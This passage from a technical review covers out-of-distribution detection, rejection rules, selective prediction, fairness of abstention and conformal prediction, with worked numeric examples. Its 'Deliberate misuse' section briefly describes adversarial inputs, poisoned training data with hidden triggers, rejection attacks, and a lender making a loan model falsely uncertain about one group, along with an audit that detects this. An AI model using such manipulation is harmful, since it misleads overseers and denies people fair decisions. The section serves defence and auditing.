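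Logit scores also had trouble separating known images from unknown ones. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. For these photos, the AUROC against unknown images was only about 0.6. Close-ups of striped surfaces, an unknown class, got the same confidence as known images. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones on average.

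The same thing happened with text. A language model labeled pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral with 96.3% accuracy. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering task. It also accepted about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. Li and colleagues count this as another failure, but those pairs use the same three labels, so an open-set system should accept them.

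### Repairs that help only sometimes

Adding an "unseen" class works if its training examples resemble the unknown inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. It recognized bottles and cans as unseen, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests of unknown classes, but it lowered accuracy on known classes by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as noisy or blurred photos. A system that learns to be unsure about anything unfamiliar may also become unsure about a known object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a fork in bad light.

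Another test measures epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data, for example by training several networks and checking how much their predictions differ. This uncertainty shrinks as known examples accumulate, but unknown classes don't become any rarer. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, the test got worse as the training set grew.

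The experiments by Li and colleagues show that a score can fail badly on one unknown class after working well on another. Their conclusion that the whole approach is misconceived goes further than this evidence. Even an indirect measure can be useful, as TRUECAM's AUROC of 0.949 on cancer slides shows.

### Why modelling the data doesn't simply solve this

A more direct approach is to model the known inputs and reject anything improbable. Normalizing flows, a kind of generative model, can compute a probability density for every image, much as Dubuisson and Masson's rule requires. This can fail badly on photographs. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a flow trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. When a photo of a house number was paired with a known photo, the flow gave the house number the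 higher density about 94% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.064, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that such failures occur particularly when the unknown images are simpler than the known ones. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, give the formula behind this:

average log density of known inputs − average log density of unknown inputs = D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

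P is the distribution of known inputs, Q that of unknown inputs, and M the model. D measures how badly the model describes a distribution, and H is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. The left side should be positive for the test to work. Suppose D(P‖M) is 0, meaning the model describes the known inputs perfectly, and D(Q‖M) is 500. If the known inputs have 800 more units of entropy than the unknown ones, the left side is 500 − 800 = −300, so the unknown inputs look more probable on average.

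Kim and Yoon checked this by adding random noise to the house-number photos, which raises their entropy. A small amount of noise brought the AUROC close to 1, although the photos still showed house numbers.

Better density models don't necessarily fix the problem. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that density depends on how the data is described. For example, if squares have sides spread evenly between 1 and 2 centimetres, all sizes have the same density when measured by side, but the smallest squares have twice the density of the largest when measured by area. Switching from side to area could therefore make a density threshold reject the large squares, even though the squares haven't changed.

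Li and colleagues give an example in which an accurate model detects unknown inputs worse than an inaccurate one. Known inputs are numbers spread around 0, and unknown inputs are numbers spread around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model of the known inputs rates −2 as just as unusual as 2, although few unknown inputs are negative. Its AUROC is about 0.86. An inaccurate model centred far below zero rates larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92. Something similar can happen with real images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows detected unknown inputs as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better.

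Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether an input's density is typical of known inputs, so that an unusually high density also counts as evidence that the input is unknown. This worked in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which property is measured. If known inputs are long lists of random numbers centred on zero, a list of only zeros has a typical average, but its numbers vary far too little.

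Flows work much better on tables of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested one on 47 datasets, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of 14 methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer measurements, usually under 100 compared with 3,072 in a tiny colour photo, and to weaker correlations between those measurements. But they define failure relative to other methods. The flow did worse than chance on one dataset, which they didn't count as a failure because most of the other methods did too.

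### When detection can be learned at all

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone. They considered families of situations, where each situation pairs a source of known inputs with a source of unknown ones. Detection is learnable for a family if a single algorithm approaches the lowest possible error in every situation in that family as the number of known examples grows.

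They proved that this is impossible if the family includes every situation. One reason is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose pastry forks are an unknown class, and 10% of them look exactly like 10% of ordinary forks. If 1% of all inputs are pastry forks, accepting these lookalikes as ordinary forks causes errors on 0.1% of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If 60% are pastry forks, accepting them causes errors on 6% of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 4%. Whether the system should accept or reject the lookalikes therefore depends on how common pastry forks are, which it can't learn from photos of ordinary forks.

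The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs and doesn't depend on that proportion.

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown classes do not overlap. The training photos may include no carving forks, which have two tines. Carving forks could be rare members of the class "fork" or an unknown class, and the training photos would be the same in either case. A larger collection might settle the question, but a collection of any fixed size could still miss rarer members. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little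 in practice.

The results are more encouraging if there is a clear gap between known and unknown inputs. Fang and colleagues show that, with enough examples, a nearest-neighbour test then succeeds under suitable conditions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that having no overlap isn't always enough, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. They also prove that detection is learnable if known and unknown inputs are at least a minimum distance apart, or if they don't overlap and their densities are smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have such properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

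### Unknown inputs that resemble known classes

The theory provides the least assurance for near-known unknowns, which belong to unknown classes but closely resemble known ones. The unseen aircraft in the May 2026 study were near-known unknowns, and switching to a stronger image network made the softmax rule accept more of them with a confident label. With the energy score, the share accepted rose from 92.8% to 98.2%.

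Chen and colleagues explain that stronger features make the classifier more confident in general. An unseen aircraft that resembles a known one can land deep inside that class's region, and the classifier then gives that class a probability close to 100%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the rules didn't reject equal shares of known aircraft. When the researchers made the softmax rule strict enough to reject 69.8% of known aircraft, the share of unseen aircraft it accepted with the stronger network fell from 86.9% to 32.6%.

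Their proposed test, EGUR-A, checks whether the class with the highest logit has enough evidence to accept the input. It makes four checks:

- The input lies close enough to that class's own training examples, with a separate limit for each class.
- It lies clearly closer to them than to the examples of any other class.
- Most of its nearest training examples belong to that class.
- It is closer to the average of that class than to the average of any other.

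The weakest result counts, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A combines the weakest result with a residual, which measures how much of the input's feature list falls outside the main directions in which known examples vary.

The table compares it with softmax and with ViM, a score that also uses a residual and was the best existing method. The last three columns show how many unknown inputs each method accepted, counting only those with a top probability of at least 90%. Lower numbers are better.

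| Test set | Known inputs rejected by each method | Softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A's gains over ViM are modest, at 2 to 5 points, and all the methods reject many known inputs to get these results. When all unknown inputs are counted, not just the confident ones, EGUR-A did slightly worse than ViM on aircraft (8.8% against 7.8%) and ImageNet (12.7% against 11.6%). EGUR-A uses only known examples to set the balance between the four checks and the residual, but its rule for doing so includes a fixed correction. Without that correction, the aircraft figure would have been 11.0%, worse than ViM's. When Chen and colleagues tried the rule on a separate set of cars, it picked the best of the five available settings. They acknowledge that EGUR-A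 can't separate unknown inputs whose features completely overlap with those of known classes.

### Whether large pretrained models fill the gap

One objection to Li and colleagues is that few people now train a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks alone. Most start with a model trained on millions of images. Those images probably included many dogs and gave the model features that distinguish dogs from cats.

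The evidence partly supports this. In Li and colleagues' tests on unknown ImageNet categories, replacing a standard ResNet-50 with the largest DINOv2 model cut the share of unknown images that passed the softmax test from 77% to 56%. For the other logit scores, the share fell from around 80% to about 45%. Kim and Yoon also used outside knowledge to fix their density test. They used a pretrained network to measure how similar each image was to known ones, then added more noise to the less similar images. The test worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, so the improvement came from the pretrained network.

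Some of the apparent progress comes from models already trained on the "unknown" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden improvement in those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the unknown test images came. Such models are still useful. A bird app for 100 species, for example, benefits from being built on a network that has learned 10,000. But the test results don't show how the network would handle something that was also missing from its pretraining data, such as a new disease.

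Even the largest DINOv2 model had more than 5% irreducible error by the oracle's estimate, and the best available score did noticeably worse than the oracle. Pretraining can supply features that a narrow classifier lacks, but someone still has to work out which ones matter for a class that nobody has described. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones probably miss fewer unknown inputs.

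### Deliberate misuse

Attackers can also exploit these weaknesses by altering an input so that it looks familiar and gets a confident label, or by tampering with the training data so that a hidden trigger has the same effect. They can also cause a system to reject inputs it could have handled. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on these rejection attacks, which make a service less available or overload its human reviewers with unnecessary cases.

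The organization that runs an AI system could misuse the system's uncertainty. For example, a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could make its model artificially unsure about them. Instead of openly refusing them, it could cite the uncertainty and send them through a review so tedious that many give up.

In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues lowered a loan model's confidence in its predictions for people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model still predicted repayment correctly for about 94% of this group, as before, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the change.

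An auditor can catch this by comparing confidence with accuracy, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. Confidential Guardian uses a cryptographic proof to make this comparison on a set of reference cases without revealing the model. A mismatch calls for an investigation but doesn't prove manipulation, since a model's confidence can also be wrong by accident. The reference cases have to include enough people from the affected group. If they contained no young applicants with low credit scores, the audit would miss the manipulation.

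## Deciding when a prediction should be withheld

Even with a score for detecting unknown inputs, developers have to choose the threshold at which the system withholds a prediction. A stricter threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more correct answers. The right balance depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow set out the best possible form of his rejection rule. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it is wrong with probability 1 − p. On average, then:

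cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

cost of abstaining = d

Abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering when p < 1 − d, where p is the probability of the most likely class and d is the loss from abstaining as a fraction of the loss from an error. Naming a less probable class would only increase the expected loss. If an error is five times as bad as an abstention, d is 0.2, and the system should answer only when p is at least 80%. With two classes, p is never below 50%, so the expected loss from answering is at most 0.5, and a system with d above 0.5 should never abstain.

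The 1970 paper also shows that, if the probabilities are exact, the rejection rate at each threshold is enough to calculate the error rate without true labels. For example, an input with a top probability of 70% has a 30% chance of error. If raising the threshold slightly past 70% rejects another 2% of all inputs, errors fall by 2% × 30%, or 0.6% of all inputs.

### Unequal costs

In medicine, some errors are far worse than others. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

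Suppose a skin-lesion program gives a growth an 85% chance of being benign and a 15% chance of being malignant. Calling a malignant growth benign carries a loss of 20, calling a benign one malignant carries a loss of 1 (an unnecessary biopsy), and abstaining carries a loss of 0.5.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" | 0.15 × 20 | 3.0 |
| "Malignant" | 0.85 × 1 | 0.85 |
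| Abstain | | 0.5 |

The program should abstain. With the unequal costs, it should answer "benign" only if the chance of malignancy is below 2.5% and "malignant" only if that chance is above 50%. If both errors had a cost of 1 and the abstention cost were unchanged, it would have answered "benign", because 85% is above the 50% threshold.

The penalty for abstaining can also differ from input to input, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). It is small if a dermatologist is in the next room and large if the patient would wait three months for an appointment.

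### Adding the chance of an unknown class

So far the calculation assumes that the lesion is one of the two kinds of growth. But it could be a rash or an infection, which the program has no label for.

Suppose a lesion has a 99% chance of being benign and a 1% chance of being malignant. Calling a malignant lesion benign has a loss of 20, and abstaining has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss of answering "benign" is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the program answers. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the lesion belongs to an unknown class, and that the 99% and 1% apply only if it doesn't. Giving an unknown lesion either label has a loss of, say, 10, because the patient gets the wrong treatment. The expected loss of answering "benign" is now 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69, which is more than 0.5, so the program abstains.

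| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 | 0.69 |
| "Malignant" | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 10 | 1.44 |
| Abstain | | 0.5 |

The program should now abstain, although its odds still favor benign over malignant as strongly as before. Abstaining becomes the better choice once the chance of an unknown class exceeds about 3%.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the general rule. The system should reject an input when this score exceeds the cost of rejecting a known input:

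score = r + (c_label − c_reject) × [π / (1 − π)] × [p_unknown(x) / p_known(x)]

Here r is the expected cost of the best answer if the input is known, c_label is the cost of labelling an unknown input, and c_reject is the cost of rejecting one. π is the share of all inputs that are unknown. The last ratio is how common inputs like this one are among unknown inputs, divided by how common they are among known inputs. Multiplying the two bracketed factors gives the odds that this input is unknown, which are 5 to 95 for the lesion. Its score is 0.2 + 9.5 × 5/95 = 0.7, which exceeds 0.5.

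If unknown inputs never occur, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's. In practice, π is hard to estimate, and p_unknown is even harder to estimate because it describes inputs that nobody has collected.

### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction means answering only the inputs on which the system is reliable enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system by two numbers:

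coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers / inputs answered

The table lists ten predictions from most to least confident. The last two columns of each row give the coverage and selective risk if the system reports that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
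| 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 92% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 84% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 75% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 66% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 58% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 51% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Abstaining more often doesn't always lower the selective risk. Cutting coverage from 70% to 40% raises it from 14% to 25%, because the system withholds three correct answers but still gives a wrong one that it assigned 92% confidence.

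The area under the curve, here the average of the last column, measures how well the confidence ranks the predictions. It is about 15%, compared with 6.5% for a perfect ranking, which would put the three errors last, and an average of 30% for a random ranking. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales the area so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, which puts this example at about 0.38.

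Under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2, the system would give its top six predictions and withhold the other four. One of the six would be wrong, so the total cost would be 1.8, compared with 3 for answering everything. But many organizations can't quantify the cost of abstaining, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two alternatives. One sets a maximum selective risk and maximizes coverage. With a limit of 15%, the system in the table can answer 70% of inputs. The other sets a minimum coverage and minimizes risk. With a minimum of 80%, the system should answer 90% of inputs, because the risk there is 22%, compared with 25% at exactly 80%.

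A classifier should not aim for full coverage if some inputs belong to unknown classes. If the three errors in the table were all photos of chopsticks, an ideal cutlery sorter would withhold predictions for them and stop at 70% coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the other end of the curve, where the system must never be wrong. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and rejects an input whenever any two disagree. Suppose a program sorts teaspoons from tablespoons with a single length cut-off. If the longest teaspoon in the training data measures 14 centimetres and the shortest tablespoon 18, any cut-off in between fits, so the program rejects spoons between 14 and 18 centimetres.

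Predicting only when all the candidate rules agree guarantees zero errors if one of those rules is correct. In the worst case, however, a linear classifier has to reject every input. The guarantee also assumes that every input belongs to a known class. For example, a program that identifies tablespoons by length would accept a 35-centimetre ladle as a tablespoon, because the ladle is longer than every candidate cut-off.

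### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the true class probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence for each fork in a batch but is right about only 70% of them. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each abstention as a loss of 0.2, the classifier will answer under Chow's rule because its expected loss appears to be only 0.1. Its actual average loss is 0.3 per fork, which is more than if it had abstained.

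*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier is overconfident about forks but not spoons, it could require a probability of 95% for "fork" and 80% for "spoon". Separate thresholds did better than a single one on remote-sensing images. They can't help much when the errors vary within a class, such as when the classifier is overconfident only about forks in bad light.

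### When the training data are thin

A system may assign a 60% probability that an input is a fork because it has seen thousands of similar inputs, of which 60% were forks, or because it has seen almost none and 60% is a compromise between conflicting explanations. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that more data won't remove it, and the second epistemic.

Chow's rule doesn't distinguish them. Franc and Paplham's epistemic reject option does, by abstaining on expected regret. Regret is the extra loss compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. When every error costs 1, the formula is:

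expected regret = average of each model's top probability − top probability of the averaged models

The averages include all models that remain plausible after training, weighted by how plausible they are. The table shows two photos and two equally plausible models.

| Photo | Model A | Model B | Average | Chance of error | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spork | Fork 60%, spoon 40% | Fork 60%, spoon 40% | Fork 60% | 40% | 0% |
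| Odd utensil | Fork 95%, spoon 5% | Fork 25%, spoon 75% | Fork 60% | 40% | 25% |

For the odd utensil, someone who knew which model was true would be right 95% of the time if that model was A and 75% if it was B. That averages 85%, while the system is right 60% of the time, so the expected regret is 25 percentage points. For the spork, nobody could be right more than 60% of the time.

With an abstention penalty of 0.3, Chow's rule rejects both photos. The epistemic rule, with a regret limit of 10%, rejects only the odd utensil and answers "fork" for the spork despite a 40% chance of being wrong. Answering makes sense if abstentions are meant to show where the system needs more training examples, but much less sense if errors do harm, because a misdiagnosed cancer harms the patient even if an ideal predictor could have made the same mistake.

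Paplhám and colleagues connect the two rules. If a system must keep both its error rate and its regret below set limits, the best score is a weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part. Equal weights give Chow's rule, and putting all the weight on the epistemic part gives the regret rule.

Franc and Paplham tested the regret rule only on simulated data, in which a program learned a curve from noisy points. In 3,000 trials for each size of training set, the rule had the lowest average regret across all levels of coverage. With little data, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. The difference grew with more data. Applying the regret rule to large neural networks would require heavy approximation, since nobody can average over all their plausible versions.

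An input can also have low regret without belonging to a known class. Both models in the table can predict only "fork" or "spoon." If every plausible model classifies a pair of chopsticks as a fork with 95% confidence, the expected regret is zero.

### Why one score rarely serves both purposes

A system meant to avoid wrong answers should reject both unknown inputs and inputs from known classes that it would probably misclassify. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary out-of-distribution detection. If forks are a known class, an ordinary detector should accept a photo of a fork even when the classifier mislabels it, but a system meant to avoid errors should reject it.

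Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show how badly the top softmax probability can do, even for a classifier that has learned its known classes perfectly. Suppose it knows only forks and spoons, and the true probabilities for two photos are these:

| Photo | Fork | Spoon | Chopsticks | Classifier's output |
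|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 0% | Fork 90%, spoon 10% |
| Second | 9% | 1% | 90% | Fork 90%, spoon 10% |

The classifier divides the fork and spoon probabilities by their total, so the results contain no information about the chopsticks. No threshold on its top probability can accept the first photo and reject the second. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some situations no threshold on this score matches the best rule. They add that the maximum logit can fail too, because it also contains no direct information about the unknown inputs.

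A score that measures only unfamiliarity can miss known inputs that the system is likely to get wrong. Franc and colleagues compared several scores on artificial data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. A score based only on unfamiliarity met both limits, with errors on 15.7% of the known inputs it accepted. A score based only on the chance of error couldn't meet both. Combining the two scores in the best mix for these limits reduced the error rate to 13.3%.

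Methods designed for ambiguous inputs also catch some unfamiliar ones. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 such methods on two collections of digit images. When tuned to answer 70% of ordinary images and reject the other 30%, 11 of them answered fewer than 1% of out-of-distribution images. But none of the 16 rejected every out-of-distribution image when tuned to answer 99% of ordinary ones.

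Paplhám and colleagues found a similar mismatch for epistemic uncertainty. They tested 14 methods on image collections in which several people had labelled each picture, using the spread of labels to estimate the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photos, they ranked the methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected out-of-distribution images. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images were similar to the known ones and 0.04 when they were very different. The correlations were higher on a collection of faces labelled by age, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method that detects unknown inputs well may therefore be poor at finding where its training data are sparse.

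Narasimhan and colleagues also recommend combining two scores, and their method works with existing scores for each purpose. Keeping the scores separate also preserves the reason for a rejection. With only a single combined score, a classifier that knows forks and spoons can't report whether it rejected an input because it resembled both, like a spork, or because it fit neither, like a pair of chopsticks.

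### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A rule for withholding predictions can lower the overall error rate and still make results worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photos, X-rays and text on which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. For example, a program meant to detect fluid around the lungs may learn to detect the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

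Average accuracy rose with more abstention on all five collections, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On three collections, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In the remaining task, recognizing hair colour in celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

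An invented example shows how this can happen. The system answers only when it is sure.

| Group | Sure, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Sure, wrong | Accuracy on all | Accuracy when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 700 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 89% | 95% |
| Small | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 33% |
| Both | 720 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 84% | 90% |

The shortcut makes the system confidently wrong about much of the small group, and these errors remain because abstaining removes only low-confidence answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

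A partial remedy is to train the classifier to reduce its error on the group it classifies least accurately, instead of its average error. With this training, abstention consistently improved accuracy on that group. The method requires a group label for every training example, which many datasets don't include.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention affects groups unequally, because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this effect in three models that match images to text, including two versions of CLIP. They used photos of land birds and water birds, some against the wrong kind of background, and set a threshold meant to have the models answer 80% of them. When the threshold was applied to the margin between the top two logits, coverage of the least-answered group was 13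 to 22 points below overall coverage. Using the maximum logit instead reduced this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

This didn't carry over to a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings. There the maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and did little to improve coverage in one of the models. Sahoo and colleagues also compared it with adding random noise to the margin. Noise evens out coverage because random scores don't depend on the group, but it makes abstention less useful for avoiding errors. For that model, a noisy margin did at least as well as the maximum logit on both coverage and overall error. A smaller coverage gap is therefore of little value unless the error rate also stays low.

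*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining on a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers, so a subgroup isn't denied predictions merely because it is small. The epistemic reject option does nearly the opposite and abstains where examples are scarce. Which approach is better for a small subgroup depends on what happens to people who get no prediction, such as whether they see a doctor that week or wait for months.

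## Setting the threshold when unknown inputs are rare and unseen

When developers have no representative sample of unknown inputs, they usually set the threshold to accept 95% of known ones. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) point out in *ASAT* that this puts no limit on the share of unknown inputs the system accepts. On a standard benchmark whose known classes were ten categories of small photos, that share ranged from 32% to 91%.

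### Estimating how often unseen classes will appear

A developer can estimate how common unseen classes are without having met one. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Their estimate uses the classes that have turned up exactly once:

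chance that the next case belongs to a new class ≈ cases that are the only one of their class / all cases

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 labelled cases, and 40 of them are the only case of their class. The estimated share of future cases that belong to a class not yet in the records is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, which is about one case in 250.

This works because the next patient is in almost the same position as a case removed at random from the 10,000. The removed case's class is missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole case of that class, and the chance of picking such a case is 40 in 10,000. Geneticists use the same reasoning to predict how often new samples will contain variants they haven't seen, which helps them decide how many more genomes to sequence.

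The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Old and new cases come from the same source, and their order doesn't matter. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- Somebody has given every case its true label, however rare. If the staff file odd cases under "other", the one-off classes disappear from the count.
- The sample reflects how often each class really occurs. Many training sets contain hundreds of examples of every class because somebody collected them that way. They have no one-off cases, so the estimate would be zero whatever the world is like.

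A classifier may also leave out classes that appear only once in the records, since one example is rarely enough to learn a class from. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which uses the number of classes seen twice to estimate the share of future inputs that will belong to classes seen once. If 15 classes appear exactly twice, that share is 2 × 15/10,000, or 0.3%. Added to the 0.4% expected from classes absent from the records, this means about 0.7% of the classifier's inputs will be unknown to it.

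*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61 divided by the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the 0.4% estimate that 40 one-off cases would give. The actual error should be much smaller with so few one-off cases, because the worst case has roughly as many classes as cases. Still, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator gets the proportion right for every possible population.

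### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a test catches 95% of unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones, which is better than most of the tests described so far. The table shows what it would do with 10,000 new cases if 0.4% of them were unknown.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Known | 498 | 9,462 | 9,960 |
| Total | 536 | 9,464 | 10,000 |

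Only 38 of the 536 flags, about 7%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than 0.4% of the known cases while still catching the same 38 unknown cases.

Benchmark results show little of this problem because benchmarks contain so many unknown inputs. In the 2019 skin-lesion challenge, about a quarter of the test images were unknown inputs, and at that rate 86% of the same test's flags would be correct. AUROC doesn't show the problem either, since it doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are. The lung-cancer system TRUECAM had a high AUROC, but it flagged 39% of lung cases while catching 99% of other cancers. If only 0.4% of its slides came from other cancers, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

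Flags are still useful. A flagged case has a 7% chance of being unknown, compared with 0.4% for cases overall, and only 2 of the 9,464 accepted cases are unknown. But anyone who treats every flag as the discovery of a new class will be wrong 93% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. Here it is with 99 examples and an error rate of 10%:

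1. Set aside 99 labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the classifier did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true class.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off, which is the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10). That is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every label, and keep the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

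If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. An ordinary fork at 93.6% gets the set {fork}, and the spork, at just under 50% each for fork and spoon, gets {fork, spoon}.

The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration data, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores and itself. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. Nothing in this argument requires the classifier to be any good, but a bad one will produce large and useless sets. (Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is confusing, because it has nothing to do with the share of inputs that a system answers.)

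The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a system could meet it while missing the right label for most knives, as long as knives are rare.

### What an empty set means

Sometimes no label passes and the set is empty. Whether an empty set indicates an unknown class depends on the score. Suppose the cut-off in the example is 0.4, so that a label needs a probability of 60%. The spork and the electricity bill both get empty sets, the spork because it fits two classes and the bill because it fits none. The chopsticks get {fork}, because softmax gives "fork" 93.6%. A conformal set built on softmax therefore fails to flag an unknown input when softmax gives a known class a high probability.

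Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, instead test each class separately, comparing the new input only with that class's own examples. If the set is empty, the input looks unusual for every known class, and the system abstains. The guarantee is also stronger, because with an error rate of 5%, at least 95% of forks get a set that includes "fork", even if forks become rarer or unknown objects start to arrive.

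Their method also uses unlabelled data. It finds regions where the inputs the system is currently receiving are much denser than the examples of any known class. If many photos of chopsticks arrive, they form such a region even if none are labelled. However, Guan and Tibshirani can only estimate how many unknown inputs this catches, and 40 cases in 10,000 would not raise the density much.

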